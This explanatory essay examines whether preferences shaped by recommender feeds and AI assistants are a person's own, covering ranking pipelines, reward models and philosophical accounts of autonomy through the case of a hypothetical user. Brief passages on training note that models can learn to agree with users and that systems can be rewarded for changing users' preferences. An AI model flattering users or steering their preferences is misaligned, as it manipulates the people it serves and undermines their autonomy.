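# Autonomy and authentic preferences under algorithmic recommendation and AI assistance: manipulation, disclosure of influence, and contestability

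## Recommenders, assistants and the preferences they act on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts, videos or products, based on predictions about that user. An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice, drafts text or acts on a user's behalf. Companies build both to serve what people want, but both also affect what people come to want, believe and choose. This influence matters for autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own motives and reasons. It matters especially for authenticity, the part of autonomy that concerns whether a desire or value truly belongs to the person who has it.

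Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have worked on the problem. Much of their argument concerns manipulation, which roughly means influence that bypasses or subverts a person's decision-making, though they have not agreed on an exact definition. The two main protections reformers have proposed are disclosure, which means telling people how a system is influencing them, and contestability, which means that affected people can in practice challenge what a system did and have someone review and change it. The influence can also benefit people. A recommender can lead someone to a musician she would never have searched for, and an assistant can explain a lease to a tenant who cannot pay a lawyer.

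### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Social media platforms use engagement as a stand-in for what users want. Engagement is behaviour that a platform can log, such as clicks, watch time and replies. A platform company may want advertising revenue, or users who are glad they signed up, but a program can't use either goal to choose what to show one person in the next half second. It can use engagement, Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, which the platform can measure for every item in the feed.

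The first step is candidate generation. No system can score billions of posts for each visit, so a fast, rough filter cuts them to a few hundred or a couple of thousand. One common method places every user and item in a mathematical space where closeness represents similarity, then keeps the items close enough to the user. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) defines the candidate set as C(u) = {i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ}, where f_u and f_i are the positions of user and item and τ is the cut-off. The filter is permissive because later stages can rank a poor candidate lower but cannot restore a missing one. On X, formerly Twitter, it gathers about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the version of the ranking code that the company published in 2025.

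A model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, based on how similar users treated similar posts. X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in the notes to its code, including those for liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, following its author, and blocking, muting or reporting.

The system next turns the predictions into one number per post by a weighted sum, S = Σ w_k p_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of action k and w_k is the weight the company gives that action. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give three of the 2023 weights: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply cut to 5.0. Two invented posts show what such a cut can do if the other two weights stay put:

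| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative claim about fasting | 2% | 1% | 10% | 0.330 | 0.160 |
| Soup recipe | 0.5% | 3% | 30% | 0.248 | 0.205 |

The fasting claim ranks first under the old weight and the recipe ranks first under the new one, although neither the user nor the posts have changed. Li and Gao rightly distinguish predicting a reaction from deciding what it is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes.

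The system makes some adjustments before the user sees a list. X's code lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise crowd the feed. Bekavac and Mayer report that, under its default settings, the 2025 version also multiplied the score of a reply from an unfollowed account by 0.75 twice. That version also mixed in advertisements and other modules at fixed positions.

The user's reaction then becomes data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this as a loop. At each time step the system displays the k items with the highest scores, the user picks one of them or something else she already knows about, and the system adapts to the choices. Some of the feedback is explicit, such as ratings and likes. Much of it is implicit, a term Klimashevskaia, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Recommender Systems*, uses for browsing history and consumption. Implicit feedback accumulates quickly.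 By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

That record is never a clean measure of taste. People choose from what they saw, and they look harder at the top of a list, so a click on the first video partly measures its position. Engineers try to correct for position. It is much harder to correct for the possibility that a month of videos has changed what the user likes, because in the log such a change can look like better prediction. (Some training objectives even reward a system for bringing the change about, a property known as an influence incentive.)

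Recommenders predict what any one person will do only weakly, although their predictions are strong across millions of users. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users engage with a little over 5%.

### From human ratings to a personal assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. That training makes it fluent and gives it a lot of knowledge, but doesn't make it reliably useful. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a bigger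 gap between the scores means a more confident prediction. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also use ratings from other AI models, and tasks whose answers a program can check.

Ratings have the same weakness as clicks because they record an immediate reaction. A rater judges one answer and usually doesn't learn how the advice turned out. If raters like answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree with users.

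Personalisation mostly happens after training. The company that runs the assistant writes standing instructions for it, and users can add their own ("be blunt", "I'm vegetarian"). Many assistants also have a memory, which is software that saves facts or summaries from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to each new request. The model need not change. It receives different text for different people, so a passing remark can affect an answer months later.

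Recommenders and assistants are converging. X ranks its feed with a model derived from Grok, its sister company's language model, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram. Shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, in turn, ask customers questions, search a catalogue and recommend products.

### What counts as a preference

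A preference is a person's ranking of options, and there are several ways to identify it. If someone watches clips until two in the morning, her revealed preference, shown by her choices, puts clips above sleep. Her stated preference, which she reports at breakfast, puts sleep first. Her considered preference is the ranking she would hold after time, relevant information and some honest thought, and it might put clips first only on Fridays.

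Recommenders mainly work from revealed preferences, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, equate with clicks, shares and likes. Their audit of Twitter compared the engagement-ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one. The ranked feed amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side and that users said made them feel worse about that side. People reply to posts that anger them, and the platform counts those replies as interest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, found a similar gap when they compared feeds with users' values. They surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’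 Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values.

Surveys are not necessarily a better guide for platforms than clicks, because people sometimes report the tastes they would like to have. Nobody can log considered preferences, which seem like the best target, and designers who claim to serve them can easily slip in their own judgements.

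Preferences also differ from beliefs, which are about how things are, and from values, which are more lasting views about what matters. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort people's motivations into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. These layers can conflict, and a new belief can change a want even if the person's values stay the same. Someone who values her health stops wanting her favourite snack when she learns it contains something she is allergic to. A feed or an assistant that changes her beliefs about food can therefore change what she wants to eat without changing her deeper motivations.

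### Preferences that form while people choose

Decades of experiments count against the idea that each person has a finished set of wants that better measurement would reveal. In the classic work on framing by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Kanwal and Tran summarise, people favour a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities are identical. If people chose from a fixed ranking, the wording should make no difference.

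People also rank options differently depending on whether an experimenter asks them to choose, to rate or to name a price. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, then put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. Choosing can also change later rankings. People tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, though Kanwal and Tran note that this happens mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain. Recommenders also influence the ratings they learn from. Li and Gao cite a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues in which a system's recommendations acted as anchors and pulled people's own ratings towards its predictions.

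Constructing a preference can benefit people, and they often need help doing it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and answer ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. Requests for examples led to an answer 85% of the time, and requests for explanations 75% of the time. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study shows that people could answer after help but gives little evidence of how firmly they held their answers.

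In their test of AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right product 94.3% of the time when it had a shopper's complete preferences. When it had five turns of conversation to help a simulated shopper work them out, the pair reached the right product only 27.6% of the time. This test has a related limit, because each simulated shopper had a fixed target item from the start. It rewards an assistant for uncovering that target but can't detect whether the assistant would talk a real shopper into wanting something else.

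These findings do not mean that preferences are arbitrary. Values are more stable than wants, and a person with long experience of sweaters or diets has more to base a preference on than a newcomer does. The findings apply most strongly when someone has only a mild interest in a subject and knows little about it.

### Where a system can act on a person

A recommender first influences users by selecting which options to show, since they never see a post that fails candidate generation. The order of the options also matters. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so they often missed low-ranked posts. Each item is also framed by its thumbnail, its headline and the line explaining why it appears. Netflix and Spotify found that these explanations make recommendations more persuasive. Options, order, framing and defaults are all part of what behavioural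 scientists call choice architecture, the way a setting presents a choice.

Conversation gives an assistant other ways to influence users. Its questions can make them consider something new, as when it asks a first-time hiker whether she needs wide boots and she realises that boots come in different widths. A question can also give the user a new goal. An assistant goes further when it gives advice, because it offers reasons and says which option is better. If it acts for the user, by booking a table or filling a shopping basket, it can settle a choice before the user has seen the alternatives.

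### Ana's year

Ana is a hypothetical user of both recommenders and assistants. In January a friend sends her a ten-minute home workout video. She is mildly interested in getting fitter, so she watches it and a few more. In her video feed's data, many people who finish workout clips also finish videos about what fit people eat in a day, so the feed shows her some. Ana finishes those too. By April about half her feed is about food.

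A woman asks her AI assistant for some healthy dinners, and it asks whether she has a daily calorie target. She had never considered one, but she picks a number. The assistant saves it. In July, when she wants a restaurant for her sister's birthday, the assistant first suggests a place that prints calories on the menu. By autumn it fills her grocery basket every week, and she rarely changes it.

In December Ana weighs her meals, eats no bread or sugar, and turns down most invitations to dinner. Suppose she is in good health, none of the videos contained lies, and nobody at either company set out to put her on a diet. Each step followed something she had done or said. When her sister asks, Ana says this is how she wants to live. Her clicks are consistent with what she says, and she rates the assistant highly. Yet if anyone had offered her this life in January, she would have laughed and said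 no. Is the desire to live this way Ana's own, and did anyone wrong her as it formed?

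## What makes a preference a person's own

Philosophers use "autonomous" to describe a person in general, but also to describe a person with respect to a single desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with addicted smokers, who may run the rest of their lives well but be unable to control their smoking. Similarly, Ana runs her own life in general, but she may not be autonomous with respect to her desire to eat as she now does.

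Whether that desire is hers depends partly on facts her story left open. Three versions of her could have lived through the same year and endorsed the dieting in December. Settled Ana would still endorse it if she saw the full record of clips, questions and suggestions that led to it. Recoiling Ana has never seen the record. If she did, she would be appalled, and the desire would feel foreign to her and she would want to be rid of it. Sheltered Ana would accept the record because she has nothing to compare it with. She had never thought about her health before January, and since then the only way she has come across to look after it is to count calories and give things up. She has never met or read about anyone who got fit by swimming and eats what he likes.

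### Endorsing a desire

The best-known account of what makes a desire one's own is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which observes that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

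Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same physical dependence. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants the drug and he wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to prevail. By taking that side he makes one desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so it makes sense for him to say that a force other than his own moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He can't help wanting the drug, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely, because he has made the desire his own. (There is also an addict who doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton.)

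Frankfurt wrote about free will and personhood, and other philosophers developed his idea into a theory of autonomy, on which a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. The best case for this theory is the unwilling addict, who might have the same purchase history as a willing addict but, unlike him, doesn't want to act on his craving.

On this account, all three Anas own their desire if by "this is how I want to live" each means that she wants her desire to diet to govern what she eats. How each would react to the record makes no difference, and Frankfurt accepted that consequence. In a footnote, he imagines someone deliberately turning another person into a willing addict, and writes that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking.

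In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked why a second-order volition should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. A person could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. If a third-order desire has to ratify them, a fourth has to ratify that one, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a person can stop it by identifying "decisively" with a desire. On this view, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work doesn't have to settle whether he wants to want this. Watson thought the reply was either arbitrary or self-defeating. If decisiveness only means refusing to go to a higher order, it doesn't explain the desire's authority, and if commitment explains that authority, the hierarchy of desires isn't needed.

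*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) reports that Frankfurt later compared the commitment with checking a sum, where a person may reasonably stop once she has no reason to expect a different result. In 1992 he turned to satisfaction, which he defined as having no inclination to change one's state of mind. This stops the regress because being satisfied is not another desire that needs approval. But the condition is easy to meet, and all three Anas meet it in December. Someone may have no inclination to change because she is tired, or because nothing in her feed ever gave her a reason to think about it.

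Watson proposed distinguishing what a person desires from what she values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so. His values are the principles and ends that he would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. This is closer to how people deliberate. When Ana wondered what to cook in January, she didn't think about which of her desires she wanted to act on. But a year of videos can also change what she judges to be good, and then what she would say in a cool moment will change too.

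Gerald Dworkin (1981) tried to meet that worry about the judging itself in *The Concept of Autonomy*. Like Frankfurt, he held that an autonomous person identifies with what motivates her, but he added procedural conditions on how she comes to identify with it. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, summarises the result as two requirements. Authenticity means that a person identifies with her desires after critical reflection, and procedural independence means that no influence has made the reflection alien to her. A woman who approves of her desires because a hypnotist told her to satisfies Frankfurt's condition but not Dworkin's.

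Parents and teachers also influence how a person reflects, so it is hard to say which influences make reflection alien. Vice argues, using characters from novels, that a person can meet both requirements and still not be autonomous. Whether Ana's preference is her own depends on whether the videos changed only what she wanted or also how she assesses her wants, for example by teaching her to treat any doubt about the diet as weakness. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin dropped identification as a requirement and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them.

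All these accounts have a gap that matters especially for assistants. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) points out that one can sensibly ask whether a belief is someone's own, but that the hierarchical account doesn't readily extend to beliefs. People don't normally make a belief their own by wanting to hold it. Ana might wholeheartedly want to avoid sugar because she believes it makes her sluggish, yet have picked up that belief in passing and never examined it.

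### How the desire arose

John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, made a desire's history part of the test for autonomy. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards Christman's attention to history as the crucial advance on Frankfurt and Dworkin.

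Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, later put the test in terms of alienation. In his example, a woman is devoted to revolutionary activity only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If learning this would make her disown the devotion, her autonomy is in doubt even before she learns it. For Christman, a person is alienated from a desire when she experiences it as a constraint and wants to repudiate and resist it. Disapproving of the past isn't enough, since someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became. She also doesn't have to be enthusiastic about a desire, because Christman allows for an ironic acceptance of one's own tensions. But he requires that she be able to change what she rejects, so an addict who understands himself perfectly and can't stop fails the test.

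Here Settled Ana's desire counts as her own but Recoiling Ana's doesn't, even though the two feel no different from day to day. Sheltered Ana is a harder case. Christman disqualifies reflection that takes place under drugs or intimidation, or after an education that severely limited a person's chances to raise questions and reach her own conclusions. Eleven months of food videos are much less restrictive than that, and Ana has a sister who argues with her, so her acceptance probably counts. It might not if the same feed had been her main source of information since childhood.

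Christman himself raises the most serious difficulty with an example from Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is married and devout, and on reflection he takes his feelings for a relative's friendly concern. His reflection expresses his upbringing, while the love it misdescribes is the deeper part of him. If Ana recoils, she could be in Jude's position. She may have read so much about sinister algorithms that she would disown anything a feed had introduced her to, including a good habit. Her reaction might also depend on who showed her the record and how they worded it, just as patients react differently to survival rates and death rates. Christman concedes that people often know themselves poorly, but he still thinks political institutions should treat them as the representatives of their own values. That is a good reason to respect what Ana says about herself,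 though it is weaker as evidence that she is right.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case in which a person's endorsement of her values doesn't show whether they are her own. Ann is a philosopher who works extraordinarily hard, and she came to value hard work through years of living and thinking. Beth is just as talented but wants more from life than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and, while Beth sleeps, give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. (In Mele's thin sense of the word, a person values something if she is motivated towards it and believes it to be good.) Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects on her new values, she endorses them without reservation, as Ann does.

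If only a person's present state of mind counts, Beth's values are as much her own as Ann's. Mele thinks they are not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and control what goes on in her mind, and left her with values that she can't easily shed. Her gratitude the next morning doesn't show that the values are her own, since the implanted values make her grateful. Christman can agree with Mele about Beth only by showing that the implant distorted her reflection. Frankfurt disagreed, accepting in a 2002 reply to critics that someone who receives a whole new character from a manipulator is responsible for what she then does with it.

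An agent with no past poses a problem for historical accounts. Suppose a freak event assembled a duplicate of Ann from loose matter a minute ago. She reasons and chooses exactly as Ann does, and it seems odd to deny that she governs herself just because she didn't exist last year. Philosophers distinguish a positive requirement, that an autonomous person have a certain kind of past, from a negative one, that her past not contain certain things. A negative requirement that rules out bypassing seems better, because it counts the duplicate as autonomous but not Beth.

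What happened to Ana over a year was much milder than what happened to Beth overnight. The clips and questions appealed to an interest Ana already had, she could have stopped at any point, and she could go back to bread next week. By Mele's standard, her desire is probably her own in all three versions, including the one in which she would recoil. But if every step is too small to make a person think about it, a year of steps might change her values with as little involvement from her as Beth had. Mele's case covers only a change made in one night, so it doesn't settle how much involvement is enough when the change is slow.

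### What else was on offer

On the accounts so far, a person can be autonomous whatever she wants and however she lives. Dworkin accepted that an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave. Many feminist philosophers found this hard to believe, because people who grow up under oppression often endorse it and can coherently explain how they came to do so.

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several alternatives in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). These accounts share the premise that people's relationships and social position affect both who they are and how well they can govern themselves. On modest versions, people need others' help to learn to reflect and to trust their own judgement. Marina Oshana argues, more strongly, that a person's autonomy consists partly in her social circumstances. A contented slave isn't autonomous, however sincerely he endorses his position, because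 someone else has the authority to decide how he lives. On this view, Ana has the control that Oshana requires as long as she can empty the grocery basket, clear the assistant's memory and go out to dinner without serious consequences, whatever she would think of the record.

Stoljar's own essay in *Relational Autonomy* concerns the content of preferences. She discusses a sociological study of women who had taken risks with contraception. They had weighed benefits and drawbacks, but some of the drawbacks reflected ideas about how decent women behave, such as that they don't plan for sex. Stoljar argues that a preference resting on an oppressive norm like this isn't autonomous, even if the person reasoned carefully from it. On her view, if Ana diets because the videos convinced her that a woman ought to be thin, none of the three versions of her has an autonomous preference. *Autonomy and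 Orthonomy* also makes the quality of a person's norms matter. It argues that an account of autonomy without robust normative conditions is a mistaken ideal, because governing oneself depends on being able to govern well.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), adds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, as well as suitable mental abilities and freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped for life in a pit with food, who can choose only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes choices all day but has no control over what sort of life he leads. Adequacy depends more on variety than on number, so a feed with ten thousand calorie-counting videos may offer a less adequate range of options than a noticeboard in a village hall.

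Raz also thinks that options a person doesn't know about don't help her, and that someone who drifts through life isn't its author. Sheltered Ana therefore falls short of autonomy over her health, even though swimming pools exist. Settled Ana drifted a fair amount. One can object that Raz conflates two good things, governing oneself and having many options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that self-government doesn't guarantee more options, and a prisoner may govern himself more than his guard does.

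People also adjust their desires to fit what they can get, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting them without choosing to or noticing, and the change relieves his frustration. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning from experience. A useful sign of this kind of adaptation is that the old preference returns when the option becomes available.

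Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes poorer people with less room to adjust. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in India for decades and earned less than the men for heavy work, but she didn't think this was wrong. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a bad measure of justice. She would instead measure whether people have certain capabilities, meaning real opportunities to be healthy, have friends, take part in politics and so on. People remain free not to use these opportunities, so someone who fasts despite having plenty of food still has the capability that a starving person lacks.

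In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines a troubling adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that she would probably give up if she examined it and had better conditions. Khader denies that someone with such a preference must lack autonomy. A woman who lets her husband eat first, for example, may have worked out the best bargain her household allows.

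Ana fits none of these descriptions well. She can afford bread, the bakery is open, and she is in good health. Even Sheltered Ana is not much like the fox, who had seen the grapes and wanted them, because she never felt a frustration that needed relief. She is most like Jayamma, in that neither has a picture of a different arrangement. But Jayamma's situation was unjust whatever she thought of it, and it is hard to say the same of a healthy woman with a narrow feed. Ana's withdrawal from dinners is more worrying than her diet, since friendship is on Nussbaum's list.

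The usual objection to relational and substantive accounts is that they license paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strict criteria for autonomy have led people to judge members of oppressed groups non-autonomous. A theory meant to expose an injustice can then become a reason to ignore what its victims say. Similarly, a company running a platform could decide that Sheltered Ana's preferences weren't really hers and feel entitled to replace them with ones it approved of.

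Some of this danger comes from treating a flaw in how someone's preference formed as permission to override it. If Ana never saw alternatives, it follows at most that someone might show her some. David Enoch holds that an autonomous life is better for being autonomous, other things being equal. On that view, even a successful correction makes Ana's life worse in one respect if it takes a decision away from her. Khader wants aid workers to deliberate with the people they hope to help, and to presume that these people have reasons. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen defends substantive conditions where individual rights are at stake, but asks whether reasonable people could accept the values that any given account implies. These replies make it hard to justify overriding Ana's choices. They give less guidance on which alternatives to show her, and whoever broadens her feed still has to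 decide that.

### The verdicts on Ana

| Account | Settled Ana | Recoiling Ana | Sheltered Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Dworkin (1981) | Her own, if she reflected independently | Her own, if she reflected independently | Her own, if she reflected independently |
| Christman | Her own | Not her own | Probably her own |
| Mele | Probably her own | Probably her own | Probably her own |
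| Oshana | Autonomous while she can change course | Autonomous while she can change course | Autonomous while she can change course |
| Stoljar | Depends on the norms behind the diet | Depends on the norms behind the diet | Depends on the norms behind the diet |
| Raz | Autonomous, unless she only drifted | Autonomous, unless she only drifted | Not autonomous about her health |
| Nussbaum and Khader | Not a troubling adaptation | Not a troubling adaptation | Not a troubling adaptation while she is well and could live otherwise |

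Christman's account comes closest to the ordinary suspicion about Ana, that something is wrong if she couldn't bear to know how she came to want this. But an influence that changes a person's judgement can pass his test more easily than one that changes only her wants. Recoiling Ana would be appalled because her old standards survived the year. If the feed had changed those standards too, so that a life spent weighing food seemed obviously sensible, she would look at the record calmly and count as Settled Ana. Christman's ban on distorted reflection is meant to prevent this, but applying it requires a way to recognise distortion that doesn't rely on the person's own calm.

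The table also shows that the same treatment can produce a desire that is one woman's own but not another's. Settled Ana and Recoiling Ana were treated identically, and nothing in the companies' data distinguishes them. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a desire is authentic by inspecting the system that encouraged it. For the same reason, whether anyone wronged Ana has to be a separate question from whether the desire is hers.

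Finding a suspicious origin also doesn't settle what Recoiling Ana should do next. T. M. Scanlon suggests that a desire may be part of a person through its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, even if she didn't freely adopt it. By December the diet organises Ana's week, and she may be proud of it. She could hate how it started and sensibly decide to keep half of it. *Disputing Autonomy* criticises hierarchical theorists, including Christman and Mele, for treating autonomy as a metaphysical matter rather than a normative and practical one that people claim, dispute and resolve. Ana's sister has already begun such a dispute, and within a family that may be the best test of whether the preference is Ana's own.

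### How a recommender can help

Most philosophical writing about recommenders concerns harm, but in *Recommended Selves*, Etienne Brown (2025) argues that recommenders affect authenticity for better as well as for worse. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so a person can gain in one while losing in another, and he concentrates on volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment, Frankfurt's idea, means acting on desires one reflectively endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She lacks alignment as long as she stays in law, and she had to understand what was making her miserable before she could consider leaving.

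Brown thinks that current recommenders work against alignment by design, because the behaviour they learn from doesn't reveal which desires a person endorses. The system records the same twelve seconds whether a viewer enjoyed a video, hated it or looked up because his wife was talking to him. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

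The experiment is good evidence that many people wish they wanted less of what they watch, but "by design" is somewhat too strong. Behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, but it sometimes reflects them. Ana's clicks match what she endorses in all three versions.

Brown describes how recommendations can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". In an example Brown invents, Hao, a man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties, has always known that he is attracted to men but gives it little thought. When his feed fills up with posts for gay and bisexual people, he begins to wonder what this part of himself means to him. Friends and parents help people know themselves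 in the same way, by noticing things about them. Recommendations may reveal something different because they can draw on behaviour that people don't confide even to a sister.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this kind of listening. A recommender's predictions are based on groups of similar users, but it is up to each person to decide what she believes and wants. If a wristband analyses someone's voice and classifies him as angry, he shouldn't simply accept that he is. Brown answers that Doyle's objection applies to pure deference, and that House and Hao didn't defer, because they answered the question the recommendations raised for themselves.

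Brown is more troubled by explanations that people invent. Farah, another of his characters, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed shows her posts aimed at conservative women, so she concludes that she must still behave like one, and she starts avoiding her relatives to change that. But the system may be responding to her neighbourhood, and she doesn't have the trait she is trying to overcome.

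The evidence for the benefit is one journalist's account and a thought experiment, which show that recommenders can help people understand themselves but not how often they do. Farah's case also suggests that the same feed can mislead as easily as it informs, depending on whether the user knows what "people like you" means. Brown therefore favours recommenders that explain which similarities they rely on. He also sees a drawback in giving users more control. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have asked for the one that prompted her to reflect.

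Brown's two dimensions show differences between the three versions of Ana that a single verdict on whether her preference is her own would hide. All three have volitional alignment. Recoiling Ana lacks self-understanding because she doesn't know something about her desire that would change her view of it. Sheltered Ana can't yet tell whether the diet suits her better than swimming would.

### Whether algorithmic causes are special

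A sceptic may object that every preference has social causes, so there is no reason to single out the ones that involve an algorithm. Ana's taste for bread came from her family, and if she had joined a running club in January, she would have picked up habits from her friends as surely as she did from the feed.

Every desire has outside causes. Christman starts his 1991 paper from the fact that no person is self-made, and Baumann (2008) warns that a theory of autonomy that ignores such facts will contradict how people actually live. Having an outside cause therefore can't make a desire inauthentic, or no desire would be authentic. None of the accounts above implies otherwise. A child doesn't choose her first values, and her upbringing gives her the capacity to question them later.

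The kidnapping and an ordinary school are both social causes, but Christman has good reason to treat them differently. Watson makes a related point with the example of someone who learned as a child that divorce is wicked and still feels an aversion to it, though she sees no justification for staying married. Her upbringing explains the aversion, but it probably also explains much of what she values, so we can't tell which attitudes are hers from their social origin alone.

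The remaining question is whether feeds and assistants differ from families and friends in ways that matter. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* accepts that people have always lived within structures that guide their choices, but argues that AI poses a new risk because it can reach into deliberation itself. This fairly describes an assistant that drafts the reasons along with the recommendation. The risk is less clearly new, since priests and newspaper columnists have long given people reasons.

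Comparing the feed with one friend is more informative. Suppose Ana's friend Marta had talked her into dieting over the same eleven months. Ana would know who was influencing her and could make allowances for Marta's enthusiasms. She could ask Marta why she kept bringing up calories. Marta would see Ana turn down dinner after dinner and might start to worry. Ana could not question the feed, which chose clips by how likely she was to watch them, regardless of whether she still saw her friends. It also adjusted to her reactions within minutes, which few friends would do.

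These are all differences of degree. A cult leader or a good salesman may have all the features that make the feed troubling, while a program that recommends chess problems may have none. A feed can also correct for a narrow upbringing. If everyone in Ana's town were on a diet, a video of a seventy-year-old weightlifter eating pasta might be the first alternative she had seen.

The sceptic is therefore right that whether an influence is algorithmic makes no difference by itself, but the comparison with human influence is less reassuring than it sounds. If Marta had kept a record of everything Ana looked at, chosen each topic of conversation to stop her from leaving, and said nothing about it, most people would think that Marta owed Ana an explanation, even if Ana turned out to like the diet.

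## Manipulation, persuasion and nudging

Whether anyone wronged Ana depends on how they influenced her. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of influence, and her sister could use any of them to get her to a birthday dinner. Her sister could use rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons she can evaluate, by mentioning that an old friend is coming. If her sister owned Ana's flat, she could use coercion by threatening to evict her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining a person's options until only one is rational.

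She could also book Ana a seat and ask her to cancel if she doesn't want it, which is a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008. They use it for a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives, and that is easy and cheap to avoid. Or she could pretend that her husband has left her so that Ana comes to comfort her. This is deception, a form of manipulation that works by planting a false belief.

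Coercion and persuasion are usually both open, but coercion changes a person's options, while persuasion changes only what she thinks of them. A nudge leaves her options in place, unlike coercion, and can work without giving her a reason, unlike most persuasion. Coercion leaves her reasoning intact. If she hands her wallet to a gunman, for example, she is reasoning well about terrible options. Manipulation interferes with her reasoning, whereas persuasion relies on it.

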